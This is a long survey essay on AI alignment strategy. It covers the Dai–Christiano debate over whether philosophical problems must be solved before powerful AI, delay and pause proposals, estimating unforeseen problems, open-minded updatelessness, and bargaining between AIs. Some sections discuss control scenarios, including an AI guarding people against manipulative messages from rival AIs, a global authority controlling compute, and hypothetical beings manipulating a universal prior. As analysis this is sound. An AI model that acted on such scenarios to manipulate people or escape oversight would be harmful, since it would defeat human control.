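$$f(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{2^{\,1 + x/10}}.$$

If *f*(*x*) is the chance of solving one problem in *x* years of delay, and there are four equally hard and independent problems, the chance of solving them all in that time is *f*(*x*)⁴.

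| Years of delay | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% |
| 10 | 75% | 32% |
| 20 | 88% | 59% |
| 30 | 94% | 77% |

With a single problem, the second decade adds half as much as the first, but with four it adds slightly more than the first. A participant in the same discussion assumed instead that returns diminish steadily, so that going from six months to a year is worth at least as much as going from ten years to twenty, and is far easier to achieve. Neither curve is based on data. Dai's is also hard to reconcile with his hopes for metaphilosophy, because if one breakthrough would make all four problems solvable, they aren't independent, and the case for very long delays is weaker.

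### What Dai holds in 2025 and 2026

If anything, Dai has become more pessimistic about human abilities. In *A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence* he called humans a species with "very low strategic/philosophical competence". He favours pausing AI development, possibly for several decades, while trying to make people more intelligent. Without a long pause, he thinks at least one of the major problems will probably remain unsolved. He now suspects that if a pause is impossible, good strategic advice from AIs may matter even more than good philosophy.

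Dai still included probability theory, decision theory, metaethics and metaphilosophy in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of the AI risks he has tried to make others understand. The list also includes the interaction between bargaining and logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the results of calculations you haven't carried out. But Dai no longer thinks that attacking such problems directly is the best use of most philosophers' time, because they are so hard to solve. He would rather philosophers explained the problems to the people who make decisions about AI, since, as he argued in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), those people may well deploy an AI while problems they can't see remain unsolved.

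When Fin Moorhouse interviewed Dai for Forethought in 2026, they discussed whether a good future requires people to converge on philosophical answers, or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. Elsewhere, Dai has expressed doubts about institutions, writing that a system that lets the better arguments win presupposes some agreement about which arguments are better. He thought such agreement would probably take a breakthrough in metaphilosophy convincing enough for everybody to accept, but he asked for other ideas.

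After writing out his list, he felt somewhat hopeless about getting the right people to understand all of it. He had some hope that future AI advisers might understand it more easily, though they would have to be good at philosophy. He also suggested the less ambitious aim of convincing decision-makers that there are probably important problems that neither they nor their advisers can see. They would then have a reason to hold back even after dealing with every problem they knew about, and nobody would have to complete the list first.

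## The view that the problems can wait

Paul Christiano accepts that nobody can reliably predict every important philosophical problem that AIs will face on a deadline. He told Dai in 2017 that he didn't yet see why this was a problem for his view. He wants the first powerful AIs to keep their users safe and in charge until the users are ready to work on the hard questions themselves, which is a more modest task than doing philosophy.

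### What Christiano thinks mistakes will cost

In the 2016 comments under Stuart Armstrong's post, Christiano tentatively judged the total loss from philosophical error to be "modest over the next subjective century". He didn't define the phrase, but it usually means a hundred years as experienced by whoever is doing the thinking. Digital copies of people running a hundred times faster than a brain would experience a subjective century in one calendar year. His estimate may therefore cover much less than a century of calendar time.

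In a later comment he gave two examples of the mistakes he meant: trading off speed against safety badly, and compromising badly between different values. He wrote that getting such questions wrong in the immediate future "doesn't seem to destroy too much value in expectation". "In expectation" means averaged over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability, so a few mistakes could be terrible as long as they were unlikely.

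Christiano offered no calculation for his guess. A mistake does lasting damage only if someone acts on it before anyone notices and nobody can undo it. His guess will therefore seem plausible if you expect most early decisions by AIs to be reversible, but not if you expect AIs to face many offers that expire quickly and can't be undone once accepted.

Christiano thought he and Dai were partly looking for different things. He wanted arguments that a particular problem would be serious enough to be worth working on, while Dai wanted an argument that there would be no serious problems. Dai's standard is almost impossible to meet, in philosophy or anything else. But Christiano's standard leaves out problems nobody has thought of yet, because nobody can show how serious they will be.

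Christiano thought people could build aligned AI without a good decision theory or a good account of priors, but he counted defining corrigibility precisely as a philosophical problem that they would need, or at least want, to solve.

On Christiano's view, an AI has to learn how its users want to think through questions such as those in population ethics, but it doesn't have to learn what they would ultimately conclude. If the users believe they will think better in ten years than they would now in conversation with an AI, the AI tries to make sure they have those ten years. Christiano believed that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who works on AIs that infer human preferences, held a similar view, though he had discussed it with Russell only once and thought he might have misunderstood.

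Dai didn't think anyone could call an AI benign if it let through messages from other AIs that led its user to false conclusions. Christiano disagreed, comparing such an AI to a window, which is harmless in itself but won't protect you from seeing something that drives you crazy. He hoped that an AI that was powerful as well as benign would be enough. His view therefore depends on aligned AIs being strong enough to hold off the others.

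### The people in the box

Taylor's thought experiment is a very simple version of this plan. An AI guards some people in a secure box and gathers power for 100 years, then asks them what to do. The people don't need to have worked out their values by then, because they can decide a few questions and put off the rest for another 100 years. Taylor knew that the plan had unattractive features, including that only the people in the box survive. She asked Dai whether anyone would have to solve metaphilosophy to build this AI, and whether it would be much less efficient than a paperclip maximiser.

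Christiano thought it needed far less than metaphilosophy. The AI has to understand what it means for the box to be secure and for the people in it to control resources, which doesn't require any opinion about ethics. People can usually agree on whether someone has broken into a house, even though they have argued about ethics for thousands of years. The ideas of security and control might still be too hard to get into a machine, but Christiano didn't think that arguments about the difficulty of philosophy could establish that.

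Dai's first worry was that the people might get stuck. He thought that 10,000 of the smartest, sanest and most philosophically able people on Earth might produce a reasonable answer in 100 years. That would depend on how well they could pass on their abilities, because the original 10,000 would be dead by then. Choosing only these people would also mean that this AI started with a small share of the world's power, because everyone left out would put their resources into their own AI projects.

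Christiano thought much less was needed. He thought even one person with a day to think would be enough, and a larger group with more time would do better. As far as he could tell, the people doing the thinking only had to be good enough to make some progress. Dai answered that progress on easy problems wouldn't be enough if harder ones came later and everybody else was dead.

Christiano then explained that he meant progress towards becoming smarter while keeping their values. If people can take one safe step, the improved people can look for the next one. They would get stuck only if they reached a level where they could find no way to improve themselves further. Dai hadn't imagined that the box would contain the industry needed to enhance anyone's brain.

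Vladimir Nesov had a deeper objection to this ladder, which was that philosophers can't be ranked by ability in the way it requires because nobody has formulated the problems well enough. Two people adding up a long column of figures are trying to find the same number, even if the hurried one makes more mistakes. But a rough simulation of someone who thinks for a day may arrive at different values from a person who thinks for ten years, and may then preserve those values through every later improvement.

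Christiano's best answer is that deliberation is about as risky in the box as anywhere else people can deliberate. That is a good defence of the box, but it gives no reason to think that deliberation usually goes well.

### Patience and protection

Dai also doubted that the people would leave their power unused for long enough. He asked what fraction of all humans would vote to go back into the box for another 100 years if they still hadn't worked out how to use that power safely after the first 100.

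Christiano replied that the box could become more comfortable. It might grow into a small city and then a small country, and develop in whatever way its inhabitants thought best for sorting things out. He thought they would give up only a modest amount of quality of life by waiting.

This deals with boredom and discomfort, but some people would want to leave because they were sure they already knew what to do. In 2016 Dai worried that most people in the world may think they know what their values are and be wrong. Such people would see another century of discussion as a waste of time, or as a crime if they believed that something terrible was happening outside. The AI could require a large majority before it released any power, but its designers would have to decide beforehand how large.

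Dai's third objection was that the box would be hard to defend. Other AIs would have strong reasons to attack it, for instance by getting a manipulative message to the people inside, and an attacker would have to succeed only once. If the chance of a successful attack is 1 per cent a year, and each year is independent, the chance of surviving 100 years is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent.

Christiano didn't see why guarding the box would be harder than guarding the AI's own hardware, and he said the AI could decline to relay any messages. Dai pointed out that an AI has defences that a box of humans lacks. The AI can copy itself and check the copies against one another, spread them over different kinds of hardware in different places, and dodge attacks by accelerating sharply through space.

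Christiano replied that the problem is limited to the period before the AI can run digital copies of the people. After that, the people are software too, and the AI can protect them the same way it protects itself. If the AI takes ten years to reach that point, the same 1 per cent annual risk leaves the people about a 90 per cent chance of getting through the period when they are most exposed. The figures are invented, but they show how much Dai's objection depends on how long the people stay in their bodies.

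Dai also suspected that a clever attacker could find a loophole in whatever definition of security the AI used, and send a message that didn't count as a violation. Christiano said that nobody would need to write a definition, because the AI would work from an understanding of the idea. He asked whether Dai thought the idea of controlling resources was nearly as hard as philosophy. Dai didn't answer directly, but suggested setting aside the box scenario, which he had never considered realistic, and returning to Christiano's actual proposals.

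In answer to Christiano's question, control is probably easy to recognise in most cases and hard to recognise in a few important ones. Someone who has lost the keys to their property has plainly lost control of it. It is much less clear whether people still control their property after an AI has talked them into wanting something new. Taylor's box avoids this difficulty by sealing the people off, but real users will talk to their AIs every day.

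Nesov thought the main trouble would come at the end, when the people tell the AI what to do. By then they might have discovered new principles about how an AI should make decisions, and an AI designed without those principles might be unable to understand them. Another participant replied that the AI could do what people wanted from day to day, including stepping aside for a better design when they asked it to. Nesov wanted such an AI to decide only a small part of the future, so that people could use what they learned later to decide the rest, and he regarded stepping aside as an example of this limit.

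### The comparison with destructive technologies

Christiano's other argument, which doesn't depend on boxes, is that solving alignment only delays the need for global coordination but is still very valuable (*Handling destructive technology*, 2016). Even if people align their AIs, someone may sooner or later invent another technology that would ruin the world if even one group used it. The main actors would then have to stop everyone from using it. Christiano called acquiring this ability "getting our house in order".

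If people got organised before anyone could build a dangerous AI, nobody would build one, and they wouldn't need to solve alignment in advance. If they never got organised, some later technology would destroy them however well they had aligned their AIs. Alignment makes the difference if people can get organised, but not before powerful AI arrives. It keeps them alive and in charge a while longer, and well-behaved AIs may help them coordinate.

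Christiano thought the same reasoning covered disastrous philosophical errors. A group might be convinced by a bad argument that it should convert every star it can reach into machines for simulating one blissful moment. An authority that can stop people from releasing an engineered plague can probably stop this group too. It only has to forbid irreversible steps while the question remains open, which doesn't require the right theory of value. Christiano could easily concede Dai's point about foresight because the authority doesn't need a list of errors in advance.

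He considered destructive technologies a much larger problem than philosophical ones. Since he and Dai both expected such technologies anyway, he thought philosophical problems would mostly change the date by which people had to coordinate. He supported this with a crude numerical model.

Dai replied that unaligned AIs would gain from the hurdles and so wouldn't help to enforce a wait. Christiano had also argued in his essay that AI could be as helpful for improving coordination as for creating destructive technology, but Dai didn't see how that made it likely that coordination would come in time.

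Enforcement might also be harder for philosophy. A country that wants a nuclear bomb needs uranium and large facilities, which inspectors can look for. An AI can commit its users to a bad bargain, or change its own values slightly, without building anything. The authority would have to inspect decisions as well as factories, and it would need a way to tell which decisions are irreversible.

In a discussion with readers of his blog posts, Christiano described what such an authority might look like. He asked them to imagine a world much like ours in which a single agency had exclusive access to all technology developed since 1950. The agency would control the chip factories and the powerful computers, so nobody else could run an advanced AI. Anyone trying to get round it would need hundreds of people working together to build a parallel industry, and Christiano pointed out that the police already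 watch for groups of that size.

The readers mostly hated the idea. One said he would rather be destroyed by AI. Another asked how anybody could remove the agency from power when it had all the advanced technology. Christiano said he was describing something people could imagine, not recommending it. He compared it to the control that states already have over nuclear weapons. When a reader brought up North Korea, he answered that people had kept most actors from developing these weapons, though not all. That record is respectable for nuclear weapons, but it wouldn't be good enough for a technology that any single user could use to cause a global catastrophe.

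### Proposals to buy time

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a general argument for waiting in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, under the heading "philosophy with a deadline". If our successors will be much better at philosophy than we are, someone who answers an ancient question today only makes the answer available a little sooner. They could do more good by helping to ensure that we have competent successors. On this argument, most traditional philosophy can wait, and the urgent work is whatever has to be finished before machine intelligence arrives.

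By 2017, MIRI's researchers had also moved towards waiting. In the thread under Taylor's post, a participant reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky now preferred to begin with an AI that carries out limited tasks, and had become less optimistic about having the first AI work out what humanity would want on reflection. Late in the thread, a commenter supported this strategy, advising people to build the least powerful AI that could stabilise the world, "buy a whole lot of time", and use that time to decide what to do with the future.

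Dai said that if this was the plan, he might disagree with MIRI much less than he had thought. He had never seen Yudkowsky explain in writing why he had changed his mind, or how he meant to use the limited AI. The plan requires solving one fewer philosophical problem than the older plan, since nobody has to specify a process of idealised reflection before the AI starts work. It still needs an AI strong enough to hold back every rival, and people who will give up that power when the time comes.

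Nesov wanted to know who would be thinking during the wait, and how free they would be. He agreed with Christiano that working directly on philosophy seemed hopeless or inefficient at that point. He proposed a very long research project carried out by accurate digital copies of people and guarded by a limited AI, which might, for example, enforce a ban on other AIs and on nanotechnology outside the project.

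Nesov's main concern was that the guard, in preventing whatever it considers a mistake, might also prevent discoveries it doesn't understand. If people in the 18th century had built a machine to protect their institutions from dangerous ideas, it might well have protected slavery. He therefore wanted the guard to keep order only in a limited area and to leave some alignment researchers unconstrained. This is hard to combine with Christiano's authority, which has to be strict enough to catch every fatal error.

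The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed that humanity take time for what they call the long reflection. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord suggested that people first reduce the risk of destroying themselves to a very low level, then spend a long period thinking about what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible.

The economist Robin Hanson attacked the idea in 2021. He argued that large changes usually come from many small choices rather than one big decision, and that within a few decades these choices add up to changes that nobody could reasonably reverse. Preventing this for centuries would require very strong global controls on ordinary life, which Hanson thought were more dangerous than the mistakes they were meant to prevent.

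MacAskill conceded in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that nothing like the long reflection is likely to happen. He treated it as an ideal that people could try to approximate by keeping their options open and letting different societies try different things. This weaker proposal is sensible, but it gives up most of the protection against deadlines, because a world that keeps many options open can still suddenly lose an important one.

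### How much time people are asking for

Christiano and Nesov hope to get more time after aligned AI arrives, but the public argument in 2026 is about getting more time before it does. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies building the most capable AIs, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called for companies to slow down the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He wrote that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if people used it to advance alignment (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

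Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then try to coordinate worldwide. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, while President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

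Dai thinks people will fairly likely need at least a century for the philosophy, so a year or two would be of little direct use on his view. It would be much more useful on Christiano's, because he needs enough time to solve alignment before powerful AI arrives, and hopes that aligned AIs will then protect whatever further time people want. His plan fails if alignment takes longer than a year or two.

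Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks it will take longer. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he responded to a second essay that Amodei published on 30 November. Lifland wrote that making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown. The United States isn't nearly that far ahead of China, so he thinks the two countries would probably have to agree to slow down. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate such an agreement. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) describes him as believing that very careful operations and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

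The second essay also commits Anthropic to waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei described this as an experiment and a first small step. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) found it hopelessly inadequate. He considered a case in which AIs begin to improve themselves and need six more generations to reach the level of capability that worries him. The waiting periods would then add up to 84 days.

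## How far such problems can be foreseen

Extra time only helps with problems that people have already found or that they find before it runs out. Dai and Christiano agree that people will miss some, but neither tested this against the history of known problems. That history is short, but it gives some idea of how people discover such problems and how late the discoveries can come.

### The record so far

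The table below lists nine problems that people now connect with advanced AI. Philosophers published the two oldest. Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophy in 1969, crediting the physicist William Newcomb. *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, by Steele and Stefánsson, attributes the problem of new theories to Clark Glymour, who raised it in 1980. The other seven came from a small circle of people worried about AI: Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff, Peter de Blanc, Christiano, Caspar Oesterheld, Daniel Kokotajlo, and Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*. Most of the problems had forerunners, so choosing the first clear statement of each takes some judgement, and deciding how close each is to being solved takes more.

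| Problem | First clear statement | What prompted it | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem: whether to leave a small sure prize because a reliable predictor rewards people who leave it | Nozick, 1969 | Newcomb's thinking about the prisoner's dilemma | Open; philosophers remain divided |
| New theories: what probability to give a theory that nobody had thought of before | Glymour, 1980 | A companion puzzle about how old evidence can support a new theory | Partly solved, for restricted cases |
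| Pascal's mugging: a tiny chance of an enormous payoff can dominate every decision | Yudkowsky, 2007 | Simple hypotheses can promise payoffs that grow faster than their probability shrinks | Open |
| Ontological crises: what an agent's goals mean after it replaces the picture of the world they refer to | de Blanc, 2011 | Agents that improve their model of the world | Partly solved, for simple models |
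| Löbian obstacle: an agent that relies on proofs has trouble trusting a successor that reasons as it does | Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013 | Attempts to model an AI that modifies itself | Partly solved |
| Manipulable universal prior: the beings inside a hypothesis may distort predictions | Christiano, 2016 | Asking which programs would dominate the predictions | Open; people dispute whether it matters in practice |
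| Correlated decisions: whether to cooperate because similar agents far away will probably choose as you do | Oesterheld, 2017 | Douglas Hofstadter's 1983 argument that players who reason alike should cooperate | Open |
| Commitment races: each party gains by binding itself to a demand before the others do | Kokotajlo, 2019 | Work on agents that fix their plans early | Open |
| Unawareness in committed agents: what to do when a plan left out a possibility | Macé and colleagues, 2023 | Commitment races | Partly solved |

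Most of these problems seem to have been found by people working on something else, often a repair to an older theory, and hardly any by people trying to list what could go wrong. In 2009 Dai proposed updateless decision theory, partly to deal with cases like Newcomb's problem. An updateless agent judges complete plans from the point of view it had at the start, and follows the best one whatever it learns later. Such an agent has a strong incentive to settle on its plan early, before it learns what others will do. Macé and colleagues then pointed out that an agent that settles early may not have thought of everything that matters. That problem would have been hard to foresee in 1990, because nobody had yet proposed the theory that gives rise to it.

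None of the nine problems counts as solved. This is weaker evidence of difficulty than it looks, because people usually stop listing a problem once somebody has solved it.

### Two late discoveries

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal method of prediction using the universal prior, which gives more weight to shorter programs. In 2016 Christiano asked what the programs with the most weight would contain. Some short programs simulate universes, and some of those universes would contain intelligent beings. These beings might realise that predictors elsewhere use the universal prior, and take control of the output of the program that simulates them. They could reproduce a predictor's observations for a long time, then make a false prediction when it would serve their interests.

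Suppose an honest program, made up of the laws of physics and directions to the predictor's camera, is 1,000 bits long, and a manipulative one is 990. The manipulative program gets $2^{10}$ (1,024) times as much weight, so the predictor will almost certainly rely on it. Nobody knows which kind of program would be shorter. No computer can carry out the full method, which is one reason people doubt the problem will ever affect a real AI.

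Solomonoff's first readers seem to have had everything they needed to make the argument. They probably had no reason to look for it, because they regarded the prior as mathematics and nobody was proposing to use it to make decisions. Christiano, by contrast, was used to asking what would happen if a powerful AI relied on such a method.

Kokotajlo's 2019 post on commitment races originally said that people had been thinking about the problem since at least 2016, which he later corrected to 2009. Dai had been working on it on and off since 2009 without much progress, and he thought everyone else who tried had got stuck in roughly the same place.

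After the post appeared, a reader noticed that many of its core ideas were already in the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, which the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1960. Schelling was writing about people and governments, who usually find it hard to bind themselves to a course of action. An AI might bind itself permanently by changing its own code, and it might face others who can predict its choices by studying that code. Someone could have applied Schelling's ideas to such an AI in 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good published a well-known paper on machines smarter than any human.

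In both cases, the necessary ideas had been available for about fifty years before anyone is known to have combined them. This is mildly encouraging, because a larger or more deliberate search might have found both problems much sooner. But it also makes it likely that books people have already read contain the ideas behind other problems that no one has noticed yet.

In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson discuss gaps in awareness that range from simple oversights to missing concepts. Early industrialists couldn't have taken global warming into account, because the science they needed didn't exist. The manipulable prior and commitment races look more like oversights. If some of the problems facing advanced AI depend on concepts that nobody has yet, a more careful search won't find those problems.

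### Estimating what nobody has found

The record contains only problems that somebody found, so it can't directly show how many are left. Biologists have a method for a similar difficulty. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, they catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they make a second catch and count the marked fish in it. If the first catch had *a* fish and the second had *b*, of which *m* carried marks, then marked fish make up *m*/*b* of the second catch. They should make up about the same share of the whole lake, which is *a*/*N* if the lake holds *N* fish. So

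$$N \approx \frac{ab}{m}.$$

If biologists mark and release 100 fish, then later catch 50 and find that 10 are marked, they estimate a population of 500. Software engineers have used the same method to estimate how many faults two reviewers both missed.

Two lists of problems can serve as the two catches. Dai's list of November 2025, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, has six entries under the heading of philosophical problems, and DiGiovanni named eight topics in June 2025. Neither of them made the calculation that follows, which only illustrates the method.

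Decision theory and metaphilosophy appear on both lists. Dai's probability theory is close to what DiGiovanni calls epistemology, which would make three matches. Counting Dai's entry on bargaining and logical uncertainty as part of bounded reasoning would add a fourth, and treating metaethics and normative uncertainty as the same topic would add a fifth.

| Matches | Estimated total | Different topics on the two lists | Topics on neither list |
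|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 16 | 11 | 5 |
| 4 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 9.6 | 9 | 0.6 |

The estimated number of topics that both authors missed ranges from almost none to twelve, depending on how generously their entries are matched. It also depends on what counts as one topic. Suppose there are three matches, and each shared topic is counted as three separate problems that both authors had in mind. The lists then have 12 and 14 entries with 9 in common, and the estimate falls from 5 to under 2, even though no new problems have been found.

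Using all 25 entries in Dai's full list, with three matches, would give a total of about 67. That estimate would be inflated, because most of the additional entries concern particular alignment proposals or questions of strategy, which DiGiovanni wasn't trying to list.

A more serious fault is that the lists aren't independent. DiGiovanni cites Dai's writings, and both men write for the same small audience. Suppose there are really 40 problems and each author lists 8. If they worked independently, their lists would have 1.6 problems in common on average, and the method would give about the right answer. But suppose the second author takes four problems from the first author's list and finds the other four independently. The lists would then have about 4.4 in common on average, and the method would give an estimate of about 14 instead of 40.

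Some problems are also easier to notice than others, so even authors working independently will tend to list the same obvious ones, which lowers the estimate too. A problem that depends on a concept nobody has yet won't be on any list, so the overlap provides no evidence about it.

Lists from people who had never read one another would make a better test, and philosophers outside AI would be good people to ask. In *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to*, Dai suggested that few of them were involved because they didn't know what the problems were, so he listed some that had come up in his own thinking. This is a sensible way to recruit philosophers, but anyone who wants an independent list from them would need to ask for it before showing them Dai's.

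### Allowing for possibilities that nobody can name

People may be able to prepare for a problem without knowing what it is. The usual Bayesian account of learning doesn't help much with this, because it assumes that a reasoner starts with a complete set of possibilities and can only rule some out as evidence arrives. But before he sailed, Columbus could have listed reaching India, turning back and sinking as possible outcomes, and still have left out finding a new continent.

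In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2010) proposed that when someone becomes aware of a new possibility, the older possibilities should keep their probabilities relative to one another. Columbus is one of their examples. Suppose he had given 40 per cent to reaching India, 40 to turning back and 20 to sinking. If he now gives 50 per cent to finding a new continent, the others should fall to 20, 20 and 10. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get.

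People can also discover that an action has an effect nobody had connected with it. Karni and Vierø describe French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away from the patients. The mosquitoes that spread yellow fever bred in the water, so the bowls helped spread the disease.

Steele and Stefánsson showed that reverse Bayesianism, the rule that a new idea should not change how likely older beliefs are relative to one another, doesn't always hold. Suppose your partner claims to be working late, and you then see her go into your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair and aren't just good friends. Then somebody points out something you hadn't thought of, that your birthday is coming up and they may be planning a surprise party. This makes an affair much less likely compared with friendship, whereas the rule would have kept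 that comparison fixed. Steele and Stefánsson concluded that no general rule determines which old beliefs should survive a new idea, so the designers of an AI can't simply specify beforehand which of its beliefs are safe from revision.

Steele and Stefánsson were more hopeful about anticipating surprises in general. In the 1920s Australians released a moth that successfully controlled prickly pear, an invasive cactus, but some other introduced species turned out badly. Someone who knows this history can expect surprises from the next introduction without being able to say what they will be. Steele and Stefánsson suggested that people should most expect to have missed something when a situation is new or unusually complex. Radical technological change, one of their main examples, is usually both.

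Their proposal is to add a catch-all to the list of possible outcomes, meaning "something I haven't thought of", and to give it a probability and a value like any other outcome. They applied this to cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Suppose the outcomes that people can describe have an average value of +10, and the catch-all has a probability of 10 per cent and a value of −200. The expected value of going ahead is then

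$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-200) = -11,$$

so it would be better not to, even though everything on the list looks good on average. Karni and Vierø (2016) likewise worked out how to assign a value to consequences that nobody can yet describe and that may not exist.

An AI could apply the same reasoning to an irreversible merger or a change to its own values. The numbers are hard to choose, though. Changing the catch-all's value from −200 to −50 changes the answer from −11 to +4, and past experience is a poor guide to how bad the surprises from a new kind of machine might be. A large enough negative value would also rule out nearly every action, including precautions.

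Steele and Stefánsson also argued that you shouldn't expect your discoveries to push your beliefs in a particular direction on balance. If you expect to become less confident in something as you learn more, you should be less confident now. They thought it is usually irrational to give something up to stop your better-informed future self from changing your mind. But this reasoning concerns people who decide alone, and being unable to change your mind can be an advantage when others are watching.

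### Commitments that allow revision

In DiGiovanni's example, Alice has committed to accept any offer above 20 per cent. If Bob knows this, he can offer her 21 out of 100 and keep 79. Alice hadn't thought of Yudkowsky's policy, which is to accept unfair offers only some of the time, so that Bob gains nothing by making them. If she thinks 50 is fair, she would accept an offer of 21 with a probability slightly below 50/79, or about 63 per cent. Bob could then expect a little less than 50 from that offer, so he would do better to offer an even split.

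Alice could have left her commitment open to revision by promising to accept any offer above 20 per cent unless she later learned of a policy she would have preferred from the beginning.

Macé and colleagues developed a more general version. When an open-mindedly updateless agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it works out what probabilities it should have had at the start if it had known of that possibility. It then follows the plan that would have been best given those probabilities, among the plans consistent with its past actions. A closed-minded agent keeps its original plan.

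They illustrated the difference with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. A woman in one car loses 10 if they crash, 1 if only she swerves, and nothing if only the other driver swerves. The other driver can predict her perfectly and will keep going only if she would then swerve. She therefore plans never to swerve and expects the other driver to give way.

The other car keeps coming, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers never swerve. Let *p* be the probability she should have given to meeting such a driver. Planning never to swerve has an expected loss of 10*p*, and planning to swerve if the other car keeps coming has a loss of 1. If *p* is more than 1/10, an open-minded driver will now swerve. A closed-minded driver will keep going, and will crash if the other driver really never swerves.

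But an ordinary driver who can predict all this may keep going on purpose, to put the idea into her head. She swerves and loses 1, when a closed-minded driver would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues showed that an agent whose awareness can grow can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the plan its revised probabilities recommend. It could refuse to revise its plan whenever revising would leave it open to exploitation, but then it would crash into the drivers who really never swerve. Macé and colleagues thought it was better to follow the recommended plan and accept some exploitation. In Alice's case, Bob might likewise tell her about a new consideration because he knows it will make her accept less.

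The method also needs a way to decide what *p* should have been. If the woman divides her probability equally between the two kinds of driver, *p* is 1/2 and she swerves. If she considers how a driver who never swerves could have survived this long, she might choose 1/20 and keep going. Macé and colleagues left the choice of probabilities to another theory. DiGiovanni's example of an AI that defined wisdom in Bayesian terms shows that this other theory can be wrong.

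An open-minded agent might also decide to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues gave three possible reasons: revising plans takes more computing power, the agent may distrust what it will come to believe, and others may respond differently to an agent that won't revise. For example, others may find a fixed plan easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. In a commitment race, this gives an AI a reason to drop its revision clause early, when it knows least about what it has overlooked. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) later defended the open-minded approach and applied it to alignment, but nobody has shown that an AI under competitive pressure would stay open-minded.

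Even a well-written clause doesn't help if the discovery comes too late. If Alice hears of Yudkowsky's policy after signing an irrevocable agreement for 21, she can use the policy only in her next negotiation.

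## Bargaining between AIs

Bargaining was the first of Dai's three examples, and people had already foreseen the problem. Economists have had a mathematical theory of it since 1950. This makes it a useful test of how much foresight helps, because if finding problems were the hard part, bargaining should be nearly solved by now.

### Two rules for a fair split

The theory began with the mathematician John Nash. Suppose that two parties, A and B, know everything they could achieve together and what each would get without a deal. Write $u_A$ and $u_B$ for what an agreement is worth to them, and $d_A$ and $d_B$ for what the disagreement point is worth. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises

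$$(u_A-d_A)(u_B-d_B),$$

the product of their gains. This removes the trouble over units that arises when two agents try to add up their utilities. If you double all of A's utilities, the product doubles for every possible agreement, so the same agreement still comes out on top and nobody has to choose a weight.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rival rule in 1975. Under their rule, each party gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could get. The two rules often give the same division. But suppose that A and B have 100 units to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree, and that A has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives A about 33 and B about 67, which is two-thirds of the most each could get (50 for A and 100 for B).

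If A could use all 100 units, both rules would give each side 50. A defender of the Nash solution will argue that A's limit shouldn't change this result, because it only rules out agreements that nobody was going to choose. A defender of the other rule will argue that A should get less, because the most A could gain is now much smaller than the most B could gain. Both arguments are reasonable, and learning more about A and B wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

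Both rules also take the disagreement point as given, which rewards threats. In the earlier example, the group produces 20 units alone, the other side produces 50 alone, and they produce 100 together, so both rules give the group 35. If the other side can credibly threaten to destroy whatever the group makes on its own, the group's disagreement point falls to zero and its share falls to 25, so the other side gains 10 units without having to carry out the threat.

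### A coin flip instead of a theory

Christiano's suggestion in the 2017 thread avoided most of this. If A and B have equal influence, they build one powerful agent whose goal is to gain meaningful control over the future. Later they flip a coin to decide which of them uses that control. Neither has to compare its utilities with the other's, or know yet what it wants to do with the future. They could still bargain before the flip, when they would understand bargaining better, but Christiano thought this probably wouldn't be necessary. He expected simple mechanisms like this to capture most of the gains from forming a coalition.

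Dai objected that a coin flip favours parties that don't mind risk. In his example, A values resources linearly, so twice as much is twice as good, while B values them logarithmically, so each doubling is worth the same. He gave no figures, but it is easy to add some. Suppose each party starts with half of everything, and the flip leaves the winner with 99 per cent and the loser with 1 per cent. A's average share is still 50 per cent, so A is no worse off. For B the flip is worth

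$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log 99+\tfrac{1}{2}\log 1=\log\sqrt{99}\approx\log 9.95,$$

which means that B would be equally happy with a sure 10 per cent.

Dai also pointed out that the flip changes the disagreement point in A's favour. Once B faces the flip, it will accept any sure share above 10 per cent, and A knows this. If they then negotiated a sure split, the Nash solution would give B about 26 per cent, although B began with half.

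Christiano replied that a gamble is already the default, because an actor that doesn't mind risk can keep making risky investments until it has lost everything or can win a war. With fair bets, A has an even chance of going from 50 to 99 before it falls to 1, so B faces much the same gamble whether or not it agrees to a coin flip. Laws could forbid such bets, but Christiano thought that anyone able to enforce those laws could also prevent large coalitions. And if B had secure rights to resources in deep space, it wouldn't matter who won the race to form a coalition.

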